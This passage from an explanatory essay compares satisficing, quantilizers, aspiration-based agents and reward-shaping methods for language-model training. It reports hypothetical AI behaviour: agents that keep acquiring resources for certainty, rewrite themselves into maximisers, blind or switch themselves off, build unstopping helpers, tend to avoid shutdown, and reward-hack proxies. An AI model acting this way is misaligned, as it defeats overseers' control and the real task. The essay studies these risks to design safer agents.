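At a requirement of 80, B is more robust than A only because its error scale is a quarter of A's. A has the larger margin, at 20 points to B's 10. If A's error scale were 10 instead of 20, the two options would be equally robust, and if it were 8, A would be more robust.

Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info‐gap decision theory*, reviewed the method's use in ecology and listed arbitrary choices of this kind among their concerns. They also warned that results depend on the initial estimates and that the analysis is local, starting from one estimate and working outwards. If that estimate is very poor, it may not matter much which option tolerates more error around it. Sprenger, in a 2011 paper quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), similarly asked what justifies relying on a single estimate that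 may be badly biased. Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, concluded that the method is in principle unable to deal with the severe uncertainty Ben-Haim designed it for.

Ben-Haim answers the problem of scales with a theorem about the probability of success. It applies when every option's error, divided by that option's error scale, follows the same probability distribution. The more robust option is then at least as likely to meet the requirement, and the chooser doesn't need to know the distribution. For instance, if the errors follow bell curves with standard deviations of 20 for A and 5 for B, A has an 84% chance of reaching 80 and B has a 98% chance. At a requirement of 88, the chances are 73% for A and 66% for B.

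This answers only part of the objection. The theorem requires the scales to be right, as Ben-Haim acknowledges, and if A's standard deviation were really 8, A would have a 99% chance of reaching 80. He argues that scales are easier to learn from experience than whole distributions. That is plausible for a taxi journey or a sensor delay, where there are past errors to examine. It is much less plausible for a new kind of system, and the method can't make up for the missing record. When there are many options, choosing the most robust one also tends to favour options whose error scales are underestimated, just as choosing the highest score favours options whose scores are too high by chance.

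A further objection is that judging robustness implicitly relies on probabilities. Schwartz and colleagues reply with the example of a student choosing a college to study field biology. Brown has three relevant biologists and Swarthmore has one, so Brown can lose more of them and still be a satisfactory choice. This comparison uses no probabilities, but it treats one departure as the same amount of error at both colleges. It would mislead the student if biologists left Brown far more often than Swarthmore.

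In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine the objection for a related method from the research organisation RAND, which tests policies against many simulated futures. To say that a policy does well in more of those futures, an analyst has to weigh them, and the weights seem to behave like probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad find this hard to avoid. They see a possible answer for a version that compares sets of probability distributions instead of futures, if no single distribution in the set is the correct one. Their argument doesn't apply directly to Ben-Haim's method, which measures distance from an estimate and doesn't count futures. But his error scales also determine which surprises matter most.

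Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should prefer the policy that is good enough in the most cases to the one that is best in the most cases. They answer with an analogy to voting. Suppose a carbon tax is the best policy in 40% of cases, and two similar mixtures of taxes and subsidies are each best in 30%. The tax wins only because the mixtures split the other 60%. Counting the cases in which each policy is satisfactory avoids this, just as letting voters approve of several candidates stops similar candidates from splitting the vote.

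They suggest treating robustness as necessary but not sufficient for a good choice, so the chooser can still reject a robust option when another is better in every case. This keeps the method from recommending the slower of two otherwise identical taxis.

### Exchanging one margin for the other

Surplus performance and robustness are therefore different margins. A system can have plenty of surplus performance but little robustness, as Doyle's controllers can. How much of one must be given up to gain more of the other depends on the system. Lowering K from 10 to 5 makes the camera arrive somewhat later but more than triples the extra delay it can tolerate. An engineer who has confirmed that the delay never changes can give up some of that tolerance if a faster arrival is useful.

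Having time to spare can change which of Alice's ordinary options is better. Suppose the taxi takes 90 minutes, with an error scale of 30 because of road traffic, and the train takes 100 minutes, with an error scale of 10. With three hours available, the taxi leaves 90 minutes to spare, for a robustness of 90/30 = 3, and the train leaves 80, for a robustness of 80/10 = 8. Bob ranked the taxi higher because it was 10 minutes faster, but if these scales are right, the train is more dependable. The taxi is more robust only if Alice has less than 105 minutes, because the train's slower journey then leaves her too little time to spare.

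## Whether an agent stops when its goal is met

A computer program in Bob's place would stop at a dependable train only if its decision rule made it stop, and several different rules could count as "being satisfied with enough". Suppose a designer asks an AI agent to paint one car pink. The agent's utility, the number it uses to rate outcomes, is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A 95% chance of success is good enough. The designer could build any of these:

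- A *capped maximiser* gets no credit for a second pink car and chooses the plan with the highest expected utility.
- An *expected-utility satisficer* accepts any plan whose expected utility is at least 0.95.
- A *stopping searcher* looks at plans one at a time and carries out the first one that reaches 0.95, much like the people in Simon's model.

With this utility, a plan's expected utility is its chance of success. Suppose buying a can of paint and spraying a car works with probability 0.999, and a far more elaborate plan works with probability 0.9999. Both probabilities exceed the requirement. The capped maximiser chooses the elaborate plan because it is more likely to succeed. The expected-utility satisficer may choose either. The stopping searcher takes whichever it finds first, so it will paint the car and stop if it considers simple plans before elaborate ones.

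The capped maximiser and the expected-utility satisficer can also differ on which plans are good enough. Suppose an agent needs nine paperclips, and one plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing 10,000 and otherwise produces none. The plan yields 10 paperclips on average, so a satisficer that counts expected paperclips accepts it with a margin of 1, although the plan fails 99.9% of the time. A capped maximiser assigns no value to paperclips beyond the ninth, so it values the plan at 0.009 and strongly prefers one that is certain to produce nine.

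### Why a cap does not end the effort

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an AI with a capped goal might not stop when it reaches that goal. An AI told to make exactly one million paperclips, rather than as many as possible, can never be completely sure that it has made a million, since it might have miscounted or have false memories. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives the same argument for an agent that wants only ten. Once the agent seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming more certain than by doing nothing.

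A margin doesn't solve this problem. If Bob cared only about the chance that Alice arrives on time, a helicopter would add little, because she already has 90 minutes to spare by taxi. But he would still call for one if it improved her chance even slightly.

The argument assumes that every plan has an alternative that uses slightly more energy and is slightly more likely to succeed, so a capped maximiser has no reason to leave any energy unused. If some plan is certain to succeed according to the agent's own model of the world, the agent can't improve on it and the argument fails. That can easily happen in a board game or a small simulation, but an agent in the real world would have to rule out every possible mistake to be certain.

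Penalising effort can also end the search. Suppose that each check on the pink car cuts the chance of failure to a tenth, so that n checks leave a chance of 10⁻ⁿ. The next check then adds 0.9 × 10⁻ⁿ to expected utility. With no penalty, the agent keeps checking forever. If each check subtracts a millionth of a unit of utility, it stops after six, and if each subtracts a thousandth, it stops after three. This is the optimiser's stopping rule from the house-hunting example, and it works for the penalties that the designer included. An agent penalised for using electricity but not for inconveniencing the neighbours will still inconvenience them to make failure slightly less likely.

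The designer might try to cover everything else with a general penalty for changing the world. The agent would then have another quantity to minimise, and might take strange measures to remove the last trace of its impact. Lowering the utility of extra paperclips has a similar limitation. An agent that gets full utility for nine or ten paperclips and none for eleven has no reason to make thousands, but it still has a reason to keep counting them to be more certain of the number.

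### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

The expected-utility satisficer avoids the endless checking because it doesn't need the plan with the highest chance of success. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that such an agent could still be about as dangerous as a maximiser if it can change its own program.

His argument starts from the fact that a maximiser makes whatever decision gives the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. A maximiser therefore produces at least as much expected utility as an otherwise identical satisficer, unless other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers. Now suppose a satisficer has found an acceptable plan. It could carry out the plan itself, or turn itself into a maximiser and leave the work to its new self. If the plan is complicated and changing its own program is easy,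 becoming a maximiser is the easier way to meet the requirement.

This shows only that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to the satisficer, not that the satisficer will prefer it. One reader asked why an agent that already expected to do well enough would bother to change. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would satisfy the requirement, whereas remaining a satisficer might not. That is a good answer when the agent is falling short. But if its present behaviour already meets the requirement with room to spare, both choices satisfy it, and the argument doesn't show why the agent would prefer either.

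Another reader, BruceyB, described a case in which the satisficer does need to change. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she can refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too few. A maximiser would refuse the nine and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally can therefore meet her requirement only by becoming a maximiser before the show.

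Armstrong liked the example and added a reference to it in his post. The example depends on Sally having no margin. If she needed only eight paperclips, her usual behaviour would give her an expected surplus of 0.5, and she wouldn't need to change her program. She also wouldn't need to change it if she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, because she could plan to refuse the nine. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer that chooses whole strategies would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. A reader pointed out that the two would still differ whenever several strategies were good enough, because the satisficer wouldn't have to pick the best one.

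Several objections concerned the definition of a satisficer. One reader thought the agent's utility should include being satisfied, so that the agent gains nothing by exceeding the requirement. Armstrong answered that this describes a capped maximiser, and the two agreed the rest of their dispute was about words. Another reader suggested that an agent with several requirements would be safer, because maximising one quantity could ruin the others. Armstrong proposed combining two requirements into one by subtracting each from its utility and requiring the smaller of the two surpluses to be above zero on average.

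His combined requirement is stricter than the original pair. Suppose a plan's two surpluses are 3 and −1 if a coin lands heads, and −1 and 3 if it lands tails. Each surplus averages 1, so the plan meets both original requirements on average, but the smaller surplus is always −1, so it fails the combined requirement. The reader's main point is also still correct. As the requirements cover more of what people care about, it becomes harder to meet them all while neglecting something else that matters.

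Armstrong tried to design an agent that was required to *stay* above the threshold, and found that it could satisfy the rule by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as its expected utility was high enough. No new information would then arrive to lower its estimate.

A satisficer that never changes its own program might still build something that doesn't stop. One reader suggested that a simple way to meet a requirement is often to create a helper that gathers resources as fast as it can. The helper might then carry on after the satisficer stopped. A ban on self-modification wouldn't cover this, and a ban on building maximisers would need a definition of which machines count, since even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a particular state. The agent also has reasons for restraint, because seizing control of the world would provoke opposition and a modest request might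 be more likely to succeed. But those reasons depend on its circumstances and could disappear if it became powerful enough.

### What "good enough" leaves open

Armstrong later decided that the main problem with satisficers was less that they want to become maximisers than that their behaviour is undefined. He imagined an agent that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get enough by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could just press the button, turn the universe into cream cheese and then press it, or turn itself into a maximiser of almost anything, provided that the maximiser would also press it. Each plan meets the requirement. The rule doesn't limit the agent to the minimum necessary, although people expect a satisficer to do only that.

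A reader objected that the agent would gain nothing from the cream cheese. That is true, and a maximiser with a small penalty for effort would therefore not bother with it. But an expected-utility satisficer doesn't rank the plans that meet its threshold, so what it does depends on how its program picks among them.

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans shows how much selection can matter, using the example of a language model that can give one of three answers to a prompt. The proxy is 60% true quality and 40% a feature that human raters reward but that has no real value.

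| Answer | Probability in the base distribution | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

In ordinary use the proxy looks informative, because the model nearly always gives A or B, and A has both the higher score and the higher quality. The average quality is 0.743. A maximiser always gives C, which lowers the quality to 0.4. If 0.7 is good enough, the model meets the requirement before any optimisation, and maximising the proxy makes it fall well short of it.

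Now suppose a satisficer accepts any answer with a proxy score of at least 0.6. Both A and C pass, so the quality depends on how the satisficer chooses between them. If it tosses a coin, the average quality is 0.65. If it samples answers from the base distribution until one passes, it returns A 49 times for every 2 times it returns C, and the average quality is (0.49 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.4)/0.51, or about 0.88. If it takes the first passing answer on a list and C comes before A, the quality is 0.4, the same as the maximiser's.

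Sampling from the base distribution works well here because the bad answer is rare in ordinary use. If A and C swapped base probabilities, the same method would give an average quality of about 0.42. Raising the requirement to 0.63 would also make the method fail, because only C would pass.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that choosing at random among acceptable outcomes has another drawback. He had earlier studied why optimal agents tend to keep their options open, for example by avoiding shutdown, and he extended the result to satisficers by counting possible goals. Suppose a satisficer can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and reach any of three others. The four outcomes have different utilities, and the satisficer picks at random among those that meet its requirement. The table covers every way of assigning the utilities to the outcomes.

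| Outcomes that meet the requirement | Staying on is more likely | Both are equally likely | Shutting down is more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% of assignments | None | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | None |
| 3 | 100% | None | None |
| 4 | 100% | None | None |

Averaged over all the assignments, the agent stays on 75% of the time, however easy or hard the requirement is to meet. This is because three of the four outcomes are reached by staying on, not because the agent has any particular preference for staying on.

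The calculation depends mainly on two assumptions. It gives every assignment of utilities equal weight, although designers don't choose goals that way, and it assumes that the agent treats acceptable outcomes alike. If the agent instead shuts down whenever shutting down is acceptable, it does so in 25% of assignments when one outcome is acceptable and in 75% when three are. Under that rule, an easier requirement makes stopping more likely. Turner also claimed more broadly that no scheme based on expected utility escapes such incentives, but one critic, who works on agents that don't maximise, could find no formal proof.

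### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, a precise form of the idea of sampling from ordinary behaviour. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a competent person might take. It ranks the actions by utility and keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability. It then samples from these in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks at random from the best tenth of what the person might do. With q = 1, it copies the person, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions the person might conceivably take.

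The top group has a total base probability of q, so sampling only from the group multiplies the probability of each action in it by 1/q. If D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

for every action. Now let c(a) be a hidden cost that the utility leaves out, and suppose that it is never negative. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is

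Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The sum on the right is the expected hidden harm from ordinary behaviour. A quantilizer can therefore do at most 1/q times as much hidden harm, on average, as someone who acts normally. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

If the hidden cost in Gans's example is 1 minus the true quality, its average over the base distribution is 0.257. The two answers that pass a requirement of 0.6 make up 51% of the distribution, so q is 0.51 and the bound on the average cost is 0.257/0.51 = 0.504. The actual cost is only about 0.12, because the higher-scoring of the two common answers is also the better one. The quantilizer gives C a fifth of the time at q = 0.1, which lowers the average quality from 0.88 at q = 0.51 to 0.80, and it always gives C at q = 0.02.

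A designer who knows how much utility is enough can choose q accordingly. Suppose the utility of ordinary actions is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then runs from 1 − q to 1 and has an average of 1 − q/2. An average of 0.9 requires q = 0.2, which allows the hidden harm to grow by a factor of up to 5. Raising the average to 0.995 requires q = 0.01, which allows a factor of up to 100. The extra 0.095 of utility makes the worst possible harm 20 times as large.

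The next table subtracts the largest possible hidden cost from the average utility, for two levels of hidden cost in ordinary behaviour.

| q | Average utility | Largest increase in hidden cost | Guaranteed result if ordinary cost is 0.001 | Guaranteed result if ordinary cost is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | ×1 | 0.499 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | ×5 | 0.895 | 0.85 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | ×20 | 0.955 | 0.775 |
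| 0.01 | 0.995 | ×100 | 0.895 | −0.005 |

If ordinary behaviour has a hidden cost of 0.001, stopping at a utility of 0.9 and continuing to 0.995 guarantee the same result, and a value of q in between guarantees a better one. If the ordinary cost is ten times as large, continuing to 0.995 can cancel the entire benefit. In either case, a designer who gains nothing from utility above 0.9 has no reason to set q below 0.2. If a utility of 0.4 were enough, ordinary behaviour would already exceed it by 0.1, and the designer could set q to 1, which means no selection.

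The 0.9 in this calculation is an average, so a q of 0.2 allows actions with a utility as low as 0.8. If every action has to reach 0.9, q must be 0.1 and the factor is 10. An expected-utility satisficer that accepts everything above 0.9 and samples from the base distribution does the same thing. Taylor's rule therefore supplies what Armstrong complained was missing from the definition of a satisficer.

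### When the bound helps

A quantilizer also gets the most utility for a given limit on worst-case harm. Suppose the designer knows only that the hidden harm from ordinary behaviour averages no more than some amount. In the worst case, all of that harm comes from the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. The designer can limit the expected harm by capping that factor at 1/q. Under that cap, the agent gets the most utility by starting with the best actions and raising each one's probability by the full factor until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

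The assumption about ordinary behaviour is reasonable when the base distribution comes from a careful teacher. *When to use quantilization* explains that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make. If the teacher's ordinary behaviour does hide serious harm, a bound of five times that harm gives little protection.

The bound also gives a quantilizer some protection against becoming a maximiser. If people in the base distribution would release a maximising helper one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most one time in 10,000. An expected-utility satisficer has no such limit, because its rule for accepting a plan doesn't depend on how unusual the plan is.

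Because quantilizers favour familiar actions, they are weak at tasks that people rarely do well. If only one ordinary action in a million would solve a problem, an agent needs a q of about one in a million to find it reliably, and the bound on hidden harm rises to a million times the ordinary level. If the only actions with high utility are also harmful, no value of q can produce high utility without harm.

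Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. Suppose a quantilizer makes ten decisions with q = 0.2. Each choice can be five times as likely as usual, so a particular sequence of ten can be 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, times as likely. If a disaster requires one exact sequence and has a one-in-a-billion chance under ordinary behaviour, its chance could rise to about 1%. The guarantee is much stronger if each decision has its own hidden harm that doesn't depend on the other decisions. The expected harm from each decision is then at most five times the ordinary level, and so is the total.

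*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to long series of decisions using a generalisation of this independence assumption. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model in which each action leads to a new situation with known probabilities.) It gives an efficient algorithm to find the best policy of this kind. An agent could instead apply the quantilizer once, to complete plans. The factor of five would then cover the whole plan, but the number of plans grows so quickly with their length that the agent could not rank them all.

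It is also unclear how to train a system to be a quantilizer. A contributor to the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called this an open problem in a reply to a reader.

### Aiming at the target instead of above it

Quantilizers still prefer higher scores, though only up to a point. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his colleagues have developed agents that don't treat a higher score as better. The designer specifies an *aspiration*, a value or range of values that the agent should achieve on average. If the designer asks for 6, an average of 9 is a miss, just as 3 is.

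Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give an algorithm for such agents, which Heitzig helped to write. It can handle several measures at once. With a single measure and an exact target, it works roughly like this:

1. Before acting, the agent calculates the lowest and highest average totals that it could achieve from each situation and after each action.
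2. It gives every available action its own target. If the current target lies within an action's range, the action gets that target. Otherwise it gets the nearest end of its range.
3. It picks any action it likes. If that action's target equals the current one, it goes ahead. If the action's target is too high or too low, it picks another action that errs in the opposite direction and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that give the right average.
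4. After acting, it sees what situation it is in and sets a new target. If the action's target was halfway up the action's range, the new target is halfway up the range for the new situation.

Suppose one action is worth 4, another is worth 9 and the target is 6. If the agent chooses the larger action with probability p, its average is 9p + 4(1 − p), which equals 6 when p = 0.4. So it takes the larger action 40% and the smaller action 60% of the time.

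The fourth step matters when the agent has to make several decisions. Suppose an agent wants three apples and can buy one or two packs of three at a market. If it walks, it will certainly arrive, so it can average anywhere from 3 to 6 apples. The bus gets there in time with probability 2/3, which gives a range from 2 to 4. A target of 3 is at the bottom of the range for walking, so an agent that walks buys one pack and gets exactly three apples. The same target is halfway up the range for the bus, so if the bus arrives in time, the agent sets a new target halfway between 3 and 6 and tosses a coin to decide between one pack and two. It ends up with zero, three or six apples, each with probability 1/3, so the average is again three.

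This works because an action's range is the average of the ranges of the situations it can lead to, after adding anything gained immediately. As long as the target keeps its relative position within the range, the final average meets the target, whichever actions the agent chose in step 3. Dima and his co-authors prove that the agent fulfils the aspiration if it is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct.

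The main advantage is the freedom in step 3. Usually only a few policies maximise a measure, but many achieve a middling value, so the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues suggest avoiding situations from which the agent could cause unpredictable disorder in its surroundings, and staying close to a default policy learned from people. They advise against minimising such measures outright, since any one could be flawed, and prefer to make safer actions more likely while keeping some randomness.

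A satisficer is a special case in which the aspiration is the range from the requirement up to the highest achievable average. Even then, the algorithm often lowers the top of the range as the agent acts, so an agent that starts out accepting any surplus can end up avoiding extreme surpluses.

### What an average can hide

The guarantee is about the average, so a single attempt can miss the goal by a lot. The agent that took the bus came home with three apples only a third of the time. A designer can design the agent to prefer actions whose results vary little, but that may rule out some actions that would be safer in other ways.

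An upper limit on the average doesn't exclude extreme actions either. Suppose Alice wants between 60 and 100 minutes to spare before her meeting. The taxi would leave her 90 minutes and the train 80, which are both within the range, but the helicopter would leave her 115. An agent could still toss a coin between the helicopter and the train, because the average is 97.5 minutes. Heitzig and his colleagues give a more alarming example. An agent that has to restore the global average temperature to its pre-industrial level could, in principle, choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. They designed the algorithm to allow more moderate choices, but it favours them only with the additional safety criteria.

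Treating an overshoot as a miss can also make the agent fail on purpose. Suppose the designer of the car-painting agent asks for a success probability between 0.95 and 0.97, and the ordinary plan works with probability 0.999. The agent would have to do something else, such as leaving the car alone, about 3% of the time. A range from 0.95 to 0.9995 would allow the ordinary plan and exclude the elaborate one, which works with probability 0.9999. To set the upper limit well, the designer needs to know roughly how reliable an ordinary plan is, much as the designer of a quantilizer needs to know what ordinary actions look like.

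Dima and colleagues prove their results for a simplified world with a finite number of situations, where the agent never returns to a situation it has left and knows the probability of every consequence. They report that preliminary experiments with learning instead of a known model look promising for a single measure. The algorithm also doesn't stop the agent from causing someone else to maximise, for instance by handing part of the task to another system. The researchers acknowledge that preventing this would require an additional rule, which they leave for later work.

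Hitting a target on a flawed proxy does not guarantee quality. In Gans's example, an agent could reach an average proxy score of 0.6 by giving answer C 75% of the time and B 25% of the time, for an average quality of 0.45. It could get the same proxy score by giving A about 86% of the time and B the rest, for an average quality of about 0.86. Both policies meet the aspiration equally well. An agent that also preferred to stay close to the base distribution would favour the better one, since the model rarely gives C in ordinary use.

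## Training and sampling methods that stop at a target, and what they achieve

Developers of language models pick a score and rarely write a rule for choosing plans. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers that raise the score. If a higher score always counts for more, training keeps pushing for higher scores after the answers are good enough. Developers can change the training formula so that this push weakens or ends at a chosen score, or they can set a limit when the model writes its answers.

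### A target gap between two answers

Training reduces a number called the *loss*, and the slope of the loss determines how hard training pushes. Suppose a model scores two answers and people prefer the first. Let g be the first score minus the second, and let t be the gap the developer wants. The *hinge loss* is

max(0, t − g).

With t = 1, a gap of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.6, while gaps of 1 and 3 both give zero. Training widens the gap until it reaches 1 and gains nothing by going further. (Machine-learning researchers call g itself the margin, but the surplus over the requirement is g − t.)

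Reward models usually learn from a loss that never reaches zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers the first answer with probability σ(g) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the first answer's score minus the second's. When the judge prefers the first answer, the loss is −log σ(g). Its steepness is 27% of the maximum at a gap of 1, about 5% at a gap of 3 and 0.7% at a gap of 5, but it never reaches zero, so a wider gap always lowers the loss a little.

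Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same loss to the language model itself, without a separate reward model. Its gap, h, measures how far training has shifted the odds between the two answers. At h = 5, the preferred answer is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely relative to the other as it was before training. DPO's loss is −log σ(βh), where the developer chooses β. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses

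(h − 1/(2τ))²

instead. The developer chooses τ, and 1/(2τ) is the target gap. A gap beyond the target increases the loss, so IPO treats an overshoot as a miss.

The two methods differ most when raters agree. The table shows the gap that minimises each loss for a single pair of answers, with β and τ both at 0.1.

| Raters who prefer the first answer | Gap under DPO | Gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
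| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 11 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 22 | 4 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5 |

If a dataset contains only one judgement per pair, every pair looks unanimous. No finite reward gap between the two responses then minimises DPO's loss, so DPO keeps widening the gap until training ends.

With IPO, the developer chooses the size of the gap between two answers, and the raters' preferences determine which answer it favours. If two answers start out equally likely and all the raters prefer the worse one, a target gap of 5 makes the model choose the worse answer 99.3% of the time. A target of 1 limits this to 73%. A finite target therefore prevents little damage unless it is small.

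It also restricts only the two answers in the pair. Suppose each starts with a probability of 40%. Training could lower the preferred answer to 4% and the other to 0.03%, which gives a gap of about 5, while a third answer that nobody rated takes most of the remaining 96%. This may help explain why the 2024 study of over-optimisation in direct alignment algorithms found that quality rose and then fell under IPO and a hinge-loss method, as well as under DPO.

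### A reward that flattens for good answers

Reinforcement learning can use a similar idea. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace a reward model's score r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Below the reference, u rises almost as fast as r. Above it, u soon flattens and never exceeds zero.

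The formula follows from a definition of "good". An answer is good if a judge would prefer it to the reference, which happens with probability σ(r − r_ref) under the Bradley–Terry model. The aim is a model whose answers are distributed like the base model's good answers, so each answer's base probability has to be multiplied by its chance of being good. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base distribution ideally multiplies it by e^(u/γ), where γ is the weight of the penalty. With γ = 1, the two factors match if u = log σ(r − r_ref), the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good.

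A person would hardly notice the difference between two answers that would beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably. Yet training on the raw score with γ = 1 raises the second answer's probability by 10 times as much as the first's. With the transformed score, the factor is only 1.01.

The transformation doesn't change how the answers rank, so best-of-n sampling with one reward model would choose the same answer with or without it. Flattening matters only when the score is weighed against something else, such as the penalty for leaving the base distribution or a second reward.

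Wang and colleagues tested the method on PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model, using human judgements of how helpful and harmless an AI assistant's replies were. Their reward models had 220 million parameters. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers, estimated from 64 answers per prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference.

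Two AI judges, a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences and a medium-sized PaLM 2, compared the trained models with the starting model. Both favoured training on the transformed score over training on the raw score at every distance from the base distribution. Models trained on the transformed score also relied less on two known shortcuts, formatting everything as a list and telling the user to consult a professional. They gave fewer answers with very high or very low proxy scores than models trained on the raw score at a similar distance.

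Flattening also changes the result of adding rewards together. Suppose one answer beats its references for helpfulness and harmlessness with a probability of 0.9 each, and another with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores add up to the same total, because the second answer's large surplus in harmlessness makes up for its poor helpfulness. After the transformation, the first answer comes out ahead by a factor of about 1.8, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45. This treats helpfulness and harmlessness as separate requirements, provided that the two judgements are independent for a given answer.

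The method depends on a sensible reference. When Wang and colleagues used zero as the reference for every prompt, the results were worse than with no transformation. A reward model's zero is arbitrary, since adding the same amount to every answer's score for a prompt leaves its preferences unchanged. A reference that is too low flattens the reward before the answers are good, and one that is too high has almost no effect.

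### A newer test with eight ways to stop

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared this method with six others and with their own, Preference as Reward (PAR). PAR uses the sigmoid without the logarithm, σ(r − r_ref), so the reward stays between 0 and 1. It takes the reference, r_ref, from the starting model's answers.

Gemma2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, was trained on about 33,000 examples. The reward model agreed with the human preference on about 70% of test pairs. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged the results. The table gives each trained model's length-adjusted win rate against the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, and its score out of 10 on the MT-Bench conversation test.

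| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to a moving range | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid (Wang and colleagues) | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Average of five reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Score rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score ruined a model that had worked reasonably well. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, for example, the trained model produced a meaningless string of technical and celestial words.

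The clipped score did no better, although it has an upper limit. That limit is one standard deviation above the running average, so it rises with the scores and gives training no fixed level at which to stop. When Fu and colleagues instead capped the score at a constant such as 5, the cap reduced the damage, and lower caps helped more.

Fu and colleagues count the log-sigmoid among the methods that didn't prevent reward hacking, because its proxy score kept rising while its win rate fell. That is fair, but the table shows that the log-sigmoid avoided nearly all of the collapse. The next table compares how much reward each formula adds for one more point of proxy score.

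| Score relative to the reference | Raw score | Fixed ceiling at the reference | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | Drops from 1 to 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The log-sigmoid and the sigmoid are almost identical well above the reference, so the difference in results must come mainly from elsewhere. It may come from the choice of reference, which the log-sigmoid method sets at the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers, so its reward flattens later. It may also come from the log-sigmoid having no lower limit, since Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards, positive or negative, make part of the training procedure unstable.

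Neither formula removes the incentive completely, and the remaining incentive matters more when the penalty for leaving the base distribution is weak. Fu and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.005. At that weight, the ideal calculation for the answers with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 gives a factor of about 6 for both formulas, instead of 1.01.

The reward model also becomes unreliable before the sigmoid has flattened much. Its estimates of the chance that an answer beats the starting model's answer matched DeepSeek-V3's judgements fairly well up to about 0.8, and less well after that. At 0.8, the slope of the sigmoid is still 64% of its maximum. A ceiling at that point would fit the evidence more closely, but finding the point would require a set of independent judgements.

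PAR mostly gives developers more time to stop training. Fu and colleagues found that it did little to improve the best result reached during training, but kept results near that level for longer. When they doubled the length of training, results from the averaged reward models and the rescaled score began to decline, while results from PAR stayed fairly stable. They suggest stopping when the reward levels off, which a developer can see without running an outside test.

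### Where flattening helps less

Fu and colleagues then trained four models on a different set of conversations, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in the first test, the raw score led to reward hacking in Gemma2-2B and complete collapse in Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1-8B. PAR prevented all three failures. Qwen3-4B-Base, a more recent model, improved slowly with either reward.

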